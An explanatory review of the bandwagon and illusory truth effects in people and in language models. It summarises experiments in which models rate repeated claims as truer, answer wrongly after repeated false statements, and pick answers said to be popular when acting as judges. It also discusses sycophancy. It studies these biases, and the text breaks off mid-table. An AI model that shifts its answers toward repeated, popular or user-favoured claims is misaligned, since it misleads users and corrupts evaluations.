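# The Bandwagon Effect and the Illusory Truth Effect in Language Models

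## What are the two effects in people, and what would count as the same effect in a model?

The bandwagon effect is a shift toward an option because of reports that it is popular. The illusory truth effect is an increase in how true a statement is judged to be because of earlier exposure to it, without new evidence. Economists and psychologists have studied both effects in people for decades. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from text that people produced, and people now use them to answer factual questions, compare products and grade other programs' writing. A model would do these jobs worse if its answers drifted toward popular options or toward claims repeated in its input. Experiments can test whether models drift in this way, and most of the designs come from the human studies.

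### Following a majority

Harvey Leibenstein's *Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in the Theory of Consumers' Demand* (1950) set out the bandwagon effect for economists. *Bandwagons and Market Demand* (Gisser, McClure and colleagues, 2009) quotes a definition of the effect as the extent to which demand for a good rises because other people are also consuming it. Leibenstein distinguished this from demand based on the good's own qualities, and he called the opposite effect, in which people want something less because others have it, the "snob effect". Any test of the bandwagon effect therefore has to keep the good the same and change only its reported popularity.

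Leibenstein wrote about what people want, while Solomon Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) examined what people will say about a plain fact. Asch gathered groups of seven to nine male college students in a classroom, showed them one line beside three others, and asked each student in turn to say aloud which of the three matched the first. All but one of the students were working for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 comparisons they were told to give the same wrong answer, and the one real subject, who sat next to last, heard almost all of them before his turn. The lines they chose were off by at least three quarters of an inch, so the right answer was easy to see.

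Across 123 subjects, 36.8% of the answers on those 12 comparisons were wrong, compared with 0.7% among 37 students who judged the same lines without hearing anyone else. Subjects varied widely, with 24% never giving a wrong answer and 27% giving eight or more. Only six of the 123 went along every time, so 95% contradicted the majority at least once. In Richard Griggs's survey of 20 textbooks, as reported by the British Psychological Society, 16 gave the share of subjects who yielded at least once, but none gave the share who resisted at least once.

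Asch's result is an example of conformity, a shift toward the answer that other participants in the same exchange have given. A bandwagon cue can be as little as the statement "Most buyers chose this one," with no other participants present.

Two different motives, named by the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard in 1955, can lead a person to choose the same wrong line. Under informational influence, a person treats other people's answers as evidence, since eight people may have noticed something that one missed. Under normative influence, a person wants to fit in, or at least not stand out, and may say "line 2" aloud while still believing the answer is line 3. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, a secondary summary, attributes most of the conformity to normative influence and reports that a single dissenter among the planted students cut conformity by about 80%.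 That result alone doesn't separate the motives, because an ally makes disagreeing less embarrassing and also makes the majority weaker evidence. Asch was wary of the word "conformity" because he thought it described what had happened but was treated as an explanation. The same caution applies to a model, since saying that it conformed doesn't explain why it changed its answer.

### Believing what one has met before

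The founding experiment on repetition is Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino's *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977). In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, subjects read 60 statements and rated how sure they were that each was true or false. The statements were plausible but obscure, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" (true) or a claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial (false). Ratings rose for the statements that were repeated in every session, whether they were true or false, and did not change for the rest.

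Researchers usually express the size of the illusory truth effect as the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. In 2010 Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies and found a difference of 0.53 when they compared repeated statements with new ones, and 0.39 when they compared the first and second ratings of the same statement. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covered 182 studies and 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from that literature, and correcting for this gave an estimate of 0.37.

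That average covers very different experiments. Trivia-style statements gave an effect of 0.41 and news headlines only 0.17. When participants had to judge a statement's truth the first time they encountered it, the later effect fell to 0.10, which is not reliably above zero. When a statement was marked as false at first exposure, the average effect reversed to −0.18. Reworded statements with the same meaning gained at least as much as exact copies, with no detectable difference between the two, but only 16 of the 366 measurements involved rewording.

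Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the correct answer, though researchers long assumed it could not. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015), people who later showed that they knew a one-eyed giant is a Cyclops still gave higher truth ratings to a sentence calling the giant a Minotaur if they had read it before. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites further work from Fazio's group that found the effect even for wildly implausible statements, such as "The earth is a perfect square". The evidence for such statements is less consistent, and Ye and colleagues count them among the cases where repetition has not reliably raised belief. This may be partly a measurement problem, because someone whose belief in a square earth rises slightly from almost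 nothing will still answer "false" to a true-or-false question.

Shechter and Klauer's *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this account. In an experiment with 198 people, repetition raised "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. A mathematical model in which people consult their knowledge first, and rely on how easy a statement is to process or guess when that fails, fitted these answers better than one with the order reversed. Knowledge therefore probably matters more than Fazio and colleagues concluded, but it did not eliminate the effect here either.

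Repeating a statement makes people believe it more, but later repetitions add less. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times, asking only how interesting each one was. A week later, the same people rated how true the statements were on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64, those shown once averaged 4.26, and those shown nine times averaged 4.78. The average barely changed after that, at 4.72 for 18 showings and 4.87 for 27. The ratings tracked the logarithm of the number of showings better than the number itself.

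The usual explanation for the illusory truth effect is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. True statements tend to be easier to process in ordinary life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth too. In support of this account, people also give higher truth ratings to unrepeated statements when they are in a readable typeface or clear speech, and the repetition effect can reverse when an experiment teaches people to associate ease with falsehood. The newer referential theory holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the concepts in a statement, which makes them feel more coherent. The two explanations are compatible, since coherent links would also make a statement easier to process.

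Fluency is also part of the standard explanation of the mere exposure effect, in which familiarity raises liking or other ratings unrelated to truth. The classic cases involve neutral, unfamiliar things rather than claims. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which liking rose until about 62 exposures and then declined. The difference between the two effects matters when testing a model, because if repetition raises its ratings of a sentence's truth, interest and importance equally, the finding is about ratings in general rather than belief.

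### Where repetition can happen in a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next in a text. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training, and on the context, which is the text available to the model when it answers. The context may include instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far, and documents.

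Training sets a model's weights in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest, adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of requests and good answers, so that it responds to questions rather than just continuing text. Developers often train it further on preference data, records of which of two or more answers a rater preferred. Many raters are annotators, people paid to write, label or rate such examples. Others are language models. A language model that grades or compares texts written by other models is called a model judge.

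A claim can be repeated in a model's context or in its training text. Repetition in the context doesn't change the weights, so its influence lasts only as long as the text remains there. Copies in the training text help set the weights and can affect answers in conversations where nobody has mentioned the claim.

Neither is a perfect match for the human experiments. Hassan and Barber's participants could retain a statement over the week only in memory. In a model's context, the earlier copy remains word for word, and the model can use it directly in its computation. That is closer to reading a page that repeats the same sentence, which does not always increase people's belief. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who placed a sentence about microcredit one, three, five or seven times in a newspaper interview. Repetition increased belief, but it also made readers suspect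 an attempt at persuasion, which reduced belief.

Repetition in the training text looks more like a lifetime of hearing something said, but it is much harder to study, because a researcher has to know what the text contained or train a model specifically for the study. Claims are also often widely repeated because they are true, so a model that favours them may be right to do so. A simple correlation between a claim's frequency and the model's answers does not show whether the model is right to favour the claim or is only influenced by the repetition.

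### The minimum test of a bias

A test needs at least a control condition, in which the same model gets the same question without the majority cue or the repetition. Suppose a model recommends phone B over phone A in 40 of 100 runs when its context lists only the specifications, and in 55 of 100 when the context also includes the sentence "Most buyers chose B". The bandwagon effect is the difference of 15 percentage points. The 55% alone wouldn't show the effect, because B might be the better phone.

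The control also has to match the test prompt in other details. "Most buyers chose B" mentions B one more time than the plain version does, and a model may choose an option for that reason, or because of its place in the list. Swapping the order of the options, and running the cue for A as well as for B, helps to separate the effect of popularity from the effects of mention and position. In a repetition test, the repeated statements may have been more believable to begin with. Hassan and Barber dealt with this by rotating the statements, so that each one was new to some participants and repeated for others. The same rotation works across runs of a model.

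A model's answers must shift toward the option that the majority favours to count as the bandwagon effect, or toward a higher truth rating to count as the illusory truth effect. A change alone is not enough, because almost any extra sentence can change what a model writes. A model that moved away from popular options would be sensitive to popularity, but it would be showing something like Leibenstein's snob effect.

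Showing that a model shares a human bias, and doesn't merely have a bias, requires comparing it with people on the same items. Effects in people depend heavily on the material, as the gap between trivia and headlines shows, so a model's score on one set of statements is weak evidence of a shared bias when the human score comes from another set. Human effect sizes are fractions of the spread in the ratings, and repeated runs of one model may vary far less than ratings from different people. Dividing by that smaller spread can make a tiny shift look enormous, so it is safer to compare points on the rating scale or percentage points of changed answers.

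A shift that passes this test is not always a mistake. Other people's choices can carry information about a phone, and a sensible buyer might take them into account, depending on how independent those choices were. Asch's line-judging task was useful because the right answer was obvious, so every move toward the majority was an error.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is when a model endorses a view because the user seems to hold it. It is easy to confuse with the bandwagon and illusory truth effects because all three can lead to the same wrong answer, but they differ in what the model's context contains. In sycophancy, the context shows the user's opinion. A bandwagon cue reports what other people prefer, and in conformity, other participants have already answered. The illusory truth effect requires only that the claim appeared earlier, even if nobody endorsed it.

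A carelessly worded prompt can mix either effect with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A user who writes "Everyone knows that B is right" reports a majority and also hints at a personal opinion. A user who asserts the same falsehood in three successive messages repeats a claim, but also makes clear which answer would please them. A cleaner test of the bandwagon effect attributes the majority view to third parties and has the user either express no view or side with the minority. When the user sides with the minority, agreeing with the user and following the crowd lead to different answers. To test repetition, the claim can first appear in a neutral task, such as rating how interesting a list of statements is, where nobody has vouched for any of the statements.

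## Does a model rate a claim as truer after seeing it before?

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the first direct test of the illusory truth effect in a language model, using this kind of neutral first task. They gave the same experiment to 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants, each a run of text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from late 2022. Both the people and the model rated claims as truer if they had seen them before. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four newer models and found that truth ratings shifted a lot in two, slightly in the third and not at all in the fourth.

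### The first test

Griffin and colleagues wrote roughly 200 statements and kept 100 that differed widely on four scales from 1 to 6: how true a statement was, how interesting, how important, and how sad or cheerful. Some were obscure ("Harrison and Harrison Ltd make pipe organs") and some were plainly false ("London is closer to New York than to Rome"). Each participant rated 32 statements in an exposure phase and 32 in a test phase. Sixteen statements appeared in both phases, one for each possible pairing of an exposure scale with a test scale.

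With all sixteen pairings, the researchers could distinguish an illusory truth effect from mere exposure and check whether the illusory truth effect disappears in participants who judged the statement's truth the first time.

GPT-3 keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, so the design had to carry the exposure phase into the test. Griffin and colleagues considered three designs before settling on a fourth:

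- They could have run the two phases as separate prompts. The first would then have had no way to influence the second, so there could be no effect to find.
- They could have fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further, on the statements. That would have left a trace in its weights, but they thought it resembled learning facts at school more than reading a list a few minutes earlier.
- They could have left the first prompt and its answers in the context and added the test underneath. The model rated long lists reliably only when it wrote out each statement beside its rating, so every statement would have appeared twice before the test. The people would have needed a double exposure to match, and the text would have strained the model's limit of 4,000 tokens.

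In this design, the test prompt opened with a recap of the model's earlier ratings, in the form "Earlier you rated the interest of 'Most frogs are green' as I2". New statements and scales followed. Each repeated statement had therefore already appeared once in the model's context, with a rating attached.

The pairing and order of statements rotated across participants, much as in Hassan and Barber's study. The people, all UK residents, got the same sequences as the model. The whole survey took them about ten minutes, so they saw a repeated statement only minutes after first seeing it.

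### How far the ratings moved

Earlier studies usually treated the effect as a fixed amount added to every statement's rating. Griffin and colleagues found that the amount depended on where the statement started, and they fitted a line with two parameters:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating from participants who had not seen it before, and r′ is its average from those who had. The offset is the shift from r to r′ when r is 3.5, the midpoint of the scale. The tilt is how much that shift changes for each point r increases. A negative tilt means that statements people already believed gain less.

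For truth ratings after exposure on one of the other scales, the people had an offset of 0.26 and a tilt of −0.15. GPT-3 had an offset of 0.54 and a tilt of −0.18. For a statement that newcomers rate 2, which is 1.5 points below the middle, the formula gives:

- people: 2 + 0.26 + (−0.15 × −1.5) = 2.49
- GPT-3: 2 + 0.54 + (−0.18 × −1.5) = 2.81

For a statement that newcomers rate 5, it gives:

- people: 5 + 0.26 + (−0.15 × 1.5) = 5.04
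- GPT-3: 5 + 0.54 + (−0.18 × 1.5) = 5.27

One exposure moved the truth rating of a doubtful statement by about half a point in people and by 0.8 points in the model. It hardly moved people's ratings of credible statements.

GPT-3's offset is twice the human one, but its 95% interval is wide (0.22 to 0.95) and overlaps the human interval (0.12 to 0.39). The offset also varied much more from statement to statement in the model than in people, and Griffin and colleagues warn that 100 statements by other writers might have given a different result. Simulating a thousand participants does little to reduce this uncertainty, since they are all the same model rating the same 100 statements.

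Exposure did not reliably raise ratings on the other three scales. The offsets for interest, sentiment and importance were −0.03, −0.04 and −0.11 in people, and −0.20, 0.03 and 0.00 in GPT-3, and every interval included zero. This is the best evidence that the shift was specific to truth rather than a general effect of familiarity. GPT-3 matched people slightly less closely than the paper's summary suggests, because its tilts for sentiment and importance were both −0.19 and their intervals excluded zero. Exposure seems to have moved GPT-3's more extreme ratings on those two scales toward the middle without raising the average.

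When participants rated truth in both phases, the effect vanished, with an offset of −0.07 in people and 0.00 in GPT-3. Ye and colleagues' review found nearly the same thing in the human literature. But the recap stated the truth rating GPT-3 had given earlier, so the model could have produced an offset of zero by copying that number, without anything like a person's critical attention.

The agreement is also only in how repetition shifts ratings, and the ratings themselves can be quite different. GPT-3 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the top of the scale, while people gave it 2.0.

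Griffin and colleagues wrongly describe text-davinci-003 as trained purely on language data, without additional training on human feedback. According to *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* by Scale, which supplied the feedback, OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's model index listed the same method. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* also reports training on human feedback, and quotes Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the new model "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable". The mistake doesn't affect the measurements, but because the model was trained on human feedback, the experiment can't show whether pretraining alone is enough to produce the effect.

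### Four newer models in a news feed

Bouleimen and colleagues wanted to know whether language models can stand in for people in simulations of social media, where repetition helps false stories spread. They used Griffin and colleagues' 100 statements, which are not available online and so are unlikely to appear word for word in any model's training text. They counted 65 as false, 25 as true and 10 as matters of opinion.

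The researchers told each model that it was a Twitter/X user and gave it five feeds of four posts each. The model had to reshare, comment on or ignore every post. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and 15 others appeared once each as filler. Then, with the feeds still in its context, the model rated the repeated statement and three it had not seen before on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers used the same four kinds of rating as Griffin and colleagues, one kind per run.

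Bouleimen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and three small open models: Google's Gemma-3-4b, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which have 4, 7 and 8 billion weights. For each statement, they built ten sets of feeds with different filler and ran each set three times. They also ran the open models at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, for a total of 336,000 ratings. Temperature made almost no difference, and the researchers report that identical runs gave practically identical ratings. If so, the three repeats add little information, and the real sample is closer to a third of that total.

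The table shows the average rating of repeated statements minus that of unseen ones, in points on the seven-point scale. Bouleimen and colleagues estimated these differences by pooling all runs.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
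| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

All of these shifts differ reliably from zero except GPT-5-nano's for truth and importance. Bouleimen and colleagues sort the models into four types. They classify Gemma's result as an illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They classify Qwen's as mere exposure because all its ratings rose, with importance rising most. They find a small illusory truth effect in Llama, combined with a fall on the other scales, and no effect on truth in GPT-5-nano.

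The finding for GPT-5-nano is the firmest of the four. In a separate regression for each model and scale, its truth offset was −0.06 (interval −0.15 to 0.02), which is hard to reconcile with an effect even a tenth the size of Gemma's. Llama's classification is less certain. When Bouleimen and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the higher-temperature runs, Llama's truth ratings still rose by 0.12, but the falls in importance and interest were no longer distinguishable from zero, and the difference between its truth and importance shifts wasn't either.

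The filler posts had a surprisingly large influence on ratings. Repetition, the choice of scale and the choice of model together explained only 6.4% of the variation. Of the rest, 25.3% came from differences between the sets of feeds and 24.3% from differences between the statements themselves, so the unrelated posts around a claim affected its rating about as much as what the claim said. The design doesn't show why, but the result means that a researcher who used one fixed list of filler could easily mistake a quirk of that list for an effect of repetition.

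The model also had to react to posts in the feeds, and its reactions stayed in the context. In the paper's sample conversation, the model ignored a claim about women with unusual colour vision three times, reshared it twice, and then rated it "possibly true". A model that has reshared a claim may rate it highly to stay consistent with that reaction. Neither of the paper's statistical models includes a term for how the model had reacted, so the shift for Gemma and Qwen may reflect something like commitment as well as repetition. Giving the model the role of a Twitter user could also have encouraged credulous answers.

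### Is Gemma's shift specific to truth?

The evidence for a genuine illusory truth effect in Gemma is the gap between +0.98 for truth and +0.61 for importance. That gap disappears in a simpler analysis, in which Bouleimen and colleagues fitted the same line as Griffin and colleagues but used 4 instead of 3.5 as the midpoint, since their scale was longer. At the higher temperature, Gemma's offset was 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance.

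Both results are correct, because they answer different questions. The offset is the shift for a statement that starts at 4, while the table above gives the average over statements that start in all sorts of places. Gemma's tilts were steep, at −0.37 for truth and −0.55 for importance, so the starting points matter a lot. Unseen statements averaged 3.78 for truth and 4.52 for importance. Putting those averages into the formula gives the expected average shifts:

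- truth: 0.868 + (−0.365 × −0.22) = 0.95
- importance: 0.882 + (−0.550 × 0.52) = 0.60

These are very close to the 0.96 and 0.58 that the more elaborate model gives for the same runs. So most of the apparent preference for truth arises because Gemma rated new statements higher for importance than for truth, which left the importance ratings less room to rise. Whether repetition raises truth ratings more than importance ratings depends on which statements the experimenter picks. For a statement that starts at 2 on both scales, the formula predicts a rise of 1.6 points in truth and 2.0 in importance. For one that starts at 6, it predicts a rise of 0.1 in truth and a fall of 0.2 in importance.

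Gemma's offsets look much like Qwen's, which were 0.91 for truth and 1.00 for importance at the same temperature. In both models, repetition raised ratings on every scale, with the largest increases for truth and importance. It seems safer to describe both models as showing a broad rise that includes truth than to attribute a human bias to one and a different bias to the other.

Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Gemma comes closest to people for simulations of misinformation, but Llama is closer to the only human figures for these statements, which come from Griffin and colleagues. In people, seeing a claim before changed its truth rating but not its ratings for importance, interest or sentiment. Llama's regression at the higher temperature has a truth offset of 0.26 and a tilt of −0.15, both the same as the human figures to two decimal places, and no reliable offset for importance or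 interest. Llama differs from people on sentiment, which fell by 0.23. Some of the match is surely luck, since the scales differ in length and the models saw the claim five times while people saw it once. Nobody has run the feed test on people, so there is little evidence for ranking models by how human their response is.

The feed test also can't show whether later repetitions raise truth ratings less than earlier ones, as they do in people, because it compares five exposures with none. The filler statements appeared once, but the model never rated them.

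### False answers and long arguments

Two other lines of work often appear alongside these experiments, and both report much larger changes. In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) took trivia questions that a model could already answer correctly and put a false statement before each one. For example, they told the model that Alfred Hitchcock directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* before asking who directed it. They included the false statement one, two, five or ten times. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model still answered correctly.

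| Copies of the false statement | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 82.9 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 78.1 | 51.6 | 35.9 |
| 2 | 75.9 | 64.2 | 35.2 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 71.0 | 59.2 | 28.7 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 68.7 | 57.8 | 26.5 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o lost 30 percentage points in this experiment and GPT-3.5 lost 40, so they were resilient only by comparison with the two smaller models. Bouleimen and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as showing that both models are "resilient" to repeated falsehoods, in line with their own null result for GPT-5-nano.

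Nine further copies of a sentence contain no new evidence, so the fall in score between one copy and ten is a kind of repetition effect. The curve also flattens as human truth ratings do. But the score doesn't measure the same thing as a truth rating. The false statement contains an answer to the question that follows, so a model can go wrong by copying it. Sycophancy may also play a part, because the falsehood comes from the user. When Fastowski and Kasneci told the models to give the true answer, GPT-4o's score after ten copies rose from 68.7% to 81.0%, which suggests that part of the original drop was compliance with the prompt. They report no condition that repeats a true or an irrelevant sentence ten times. A single irrelevant sentence lowered GPT-4o's score to 95.8% and Mistral's to 86.6%, so some of the drop comes from distracting text of any kind.

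Fastowski and Kasneci call the change "knowledge drift", though they acknowledge that a prompt doesn't alter the model's stored knowledge. They also found that the models' confidence in their wrong answers, measured by token probabilities, rose as the number of copies increased.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested longer exposure and questions without a factual answer. Models chose a side on moral dilemmas, safety questions or political issues, then debated or read, and then answered again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 shifted on 54.7% of the moral and safety questions. It shifted on 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet shifted on 24.9% after debate. Reading alone had smaller effects. After reading long texts by political and historical figures,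 xAI's Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

These reversals followed new arguments, so they are not cases of the illusory truth effect. Changing position is reasonable in a debate, though so many reversals make the model hard to rely on. GPT-5's large shift is compatible with the null result Bouleimen and colleagues found for GPT-5-nano, although they note that the two don't align. One model can change its position in response to arguments while the other is unaffected by repetition alone.

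In a check that bears more closely on mere exposure, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences in each text that were most relevant to the political question. The shifts should have shrunk if the models were responding to specific arguments, but they showed no consistent change. With conservative texts, for example, Grok 4's shift stayed between 83% and 90% whether the researchers masked 10 sentences or 200. (These percentages are much higher than the overall figure because the check covered only six texts and ten issues.) Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing accounts for most of the shift. A long political book makes its main point many times in different words, so repetition may be part of that framing, but they didn't vary it separately.

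### Larger and more recent models

No published experiment appears to have tested the illusory truth effect directly in the large models of 2026. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in scope. It includes illusory truth in a broad classification of biases and tests GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. But its test questions come from four existing datasets, none of which tests whether a model rates a claim as truer the second time it sees it.

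Bouleimen and colleagues leave larger models and reasoning models to future work. They chose small models because simulations with many agents need speed, and they suspect that safety training in large commercial models may suppress human-like biases. Existing results give little basis for predicting how a large model would behave. Text-davinci-003, with roughly 200 billion weights, showed the effect, while Qwen, with 7 billion, showed a bigger shift and Llama, with 8 billion, showed hardly any. Testing a large model would probably be affordable, since Griffin and colleagues paid about $200 for all 1,000 simulated participants.

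## Do models acting as judges side with a reported majority?

Developers often have one language model grade the answers of others, because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. In pairwise judging, a model judge gets a question and two answers and picks the better one. The judge may favour an answer for its position, length or predictable wording as well as its quality. To test for the bandwagon effect, researchers add a sentence claiming that most people prefer one of the answers. Many judges from 2023 chose that answer most of the time. In 2026, several models built to choose between fixed answers at low cost still sided with the supposed majority.

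### The CoBBLEr test

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced a set of bias tests called CoBBLEr. They collected answers to 50 questions from 16 models and had each model judge the answers in pairs. In the prompt, they labelled the two answers "System Star" and "System Square", gave a reference answer, and asked which of the two was more coherent. For the bandwagon test, they added an invented statistic, such as "85% of people believe that System Star is better."

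A judge sees each pair of answers twice, and the statistic favors a different answer each time. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) reran the test in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* and give its scoring formula, which counts a pair only if the judge picks the answer the statistic favors both times. A judge that chooses at random does this in ½ × ½ = 25% of pairs, which explains CoBBLEr's random baseline of 0.25.

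The score of about 0.25 that Koo and colleagues expect from an unbiased judge applies only to a judge that chooses at random. A judge that always picks the better answer agrees with the statistic once per pair and scores 0. Judges that always pick the first answer or always reject the majority also score 0. A score far above 0.25 shows that the added sentence is changing verdicts, but a low score can have several causes.

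The scores covered almost the whole range. GPT-4 scored 0.00 and ChatGPT 0.86. Two open models, Vicuna and MPT, scored 0.81 and 0.95. Ten of the 16 models scored above 0.70.

Some of the low scores mean little because the judge often failed to name a winner in the required format, and Koo and colleagues excluded those answers. In the bandwagon test, Meta's original LLaMA gave a valid answer only 3% of the time, compared with 99% for GPT-4, so its score of 0.00 is not comparable to GPT-4's. Koala, Llama 2 and OLMo, which scored 0.13, 0.04 and 0.83, also gave valid answers less than half the time. Of the remaining 12 judges, nine scored above 0.70, and the other three were Mistral at 0.54, Falcon at 0.28 and GPT-4.

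GPT-4 did not keep its perfect score either. Its score rose to 0.06 when Koo and colleagues drew the percentage at random between 50% and 85%. When Sumita and colleagues ran the test, GPT-4 scored 0.21 and GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 0.52. The two teams may have used different versions of the models, and small differences in wording could also have affected the scores.

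### Reacting to the number or to the sentence

Koo and colleagues retested eight judges with the sentence "0% of people prefer" followed by the name of one answer. A judge that responds to popularity should avoid that answer. CoBBLEr also has a distraction test, which adds an irrelevant sentence about one of the systems, such as that it likes to eat apples and oranges. This test controls for the effect of being named, because the sentence names one answer without mentioning its popularity. The table shows how often each judge chose the named answer both times.

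| Judge | "85% of people believe" | "0% of people prefer" | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Cohere | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| WizardLM | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Baize | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Alpaca | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| InstructGPT | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Vicuna | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

ChatGPT and Cohere show a clear bandwagon effect. They chose the named answer when the statistic was high, stopped choosing it when the statistic was zero, and were mostly unaffected by the irrelevant sentence about fruit. Vicuna chose the named answer about 80% of the time whatever the sentence said. Koo and colleagues suggest that Vicuna responds to the phrase about people believing an answer is better, and not to the number. But the irrelevant sentence has no such phrase and had just as strong an effect, so naming an answer seems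 to be enough to sway Vicuna.

For most of the judges, the "0%" score is close to the score for the irrelevant sentence. This would be expected if the claim of popularity and the mention of a name have separate effects, and only the effect of the mention remains when the popularity is zero. Alpaca is the exception, and because its score for the irrelevant sentence is high, its 0.75 is not evidence of a bandwagon effect.

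### The same task given to people

Koo and colleagues also gave the bandwagon test to 75 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker judged 15 pairs of answers twice, with the statistic favoring a different answer each time. On average, the workers followed the statistic both times in 47% of pairs, compared with 81% for Vicuna. Of the 12 models that usually gave valid answers, ten had a higher rate than the workers, and Koo and colleagues conclude that most models are more biased than people.

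The workers also chose the answer named in an irrelevant sentence both times in 35% of pairs. They presumably didn't think a system wrote better because it liked fruit, so much of the 47% may come from careless or inconsistent choices. Subtracting the score for the irrelevant sentence suggests that the claimed popularity added roughly 12 percentage points for the workers, 3 for Vicuna and 80 for ChatGPT. By this measure, Vicuna, which Koo and colleagues compared with people, responded less to popularity than the workers did, and ChatGPT responded far more.

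### Swapping the majority between two opinions

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models on business decisions rather than on judging text. Each bandwagon test describes a manager's task and two labeled opinions about how to handle it, and attributes one opinion to the majority. The model answers on a seven-point scale, then gets the same task with the two labels swapped. The majority is still said to favor the same label, so it now supports the other opinion. A model that follows the majority prefers the same label both times, while one that goes by the content of the opinions switches.

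Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model followed the majority, a negative score means it opposed the majority, and random answers average 0. For most of their tests, Malberg and colleagues divide the difference between the two answers by the larger one. Answers of 3 and 1 would give (3 − 1) / 3 = 0.67, while answers of 7 and 5 would give only 0.29, so the same two-point gap produces a larger score at the low end of the scale. A score of 0.66 does not mean that a model followed the majority in 66% of tests, and it isn't comparable to a CoBBLEr score.

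| Model | Score | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.80 | GPT-4o mini | 0.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.71 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | WizardLM-2 8x22B | 0.12 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.56 | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.11 |
| Yi-Large | 0.56 | WizardLM-2 7B | 0.10 |
| Mistral Large | 0.54 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.53 | Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 |
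| Gemma 2 27B | 0.37 | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.34 | Mistral Small | 0.01 |

No model opposed the majority on average, and several barely responded to it. More capable models were not less likely to follow the majority, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Mistral Large all followed it much more than the smaller models in their families. Size doesn't explain the results either, since Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest models, had the fourth-highest score. The low score of Llama 3.2 1B is unreliable because that model failed to choose an option in a third of all the study's tests.

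### Judges that reason first

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, asked whether writing out a chain of reasoning before the verdict protects a judge from bias. They compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without such reasoning. They also compared R1-70b, a reasoning model built from Meta's Llama 3.3, with Llama 3.3 itself. GPT-4o was the fifth judge.

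Each dataset had 100 items. Four of the datasets had pairs of answers with a known preferred answer, and four had factual questions with ten options each. The researchers always attached the false majority claim to a wrong answer. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the claim, averaged here over the four datasets of each kind.

| Judge | Preference, no claim | Preference, false claim | Factual, no claim | Factual, false claim |
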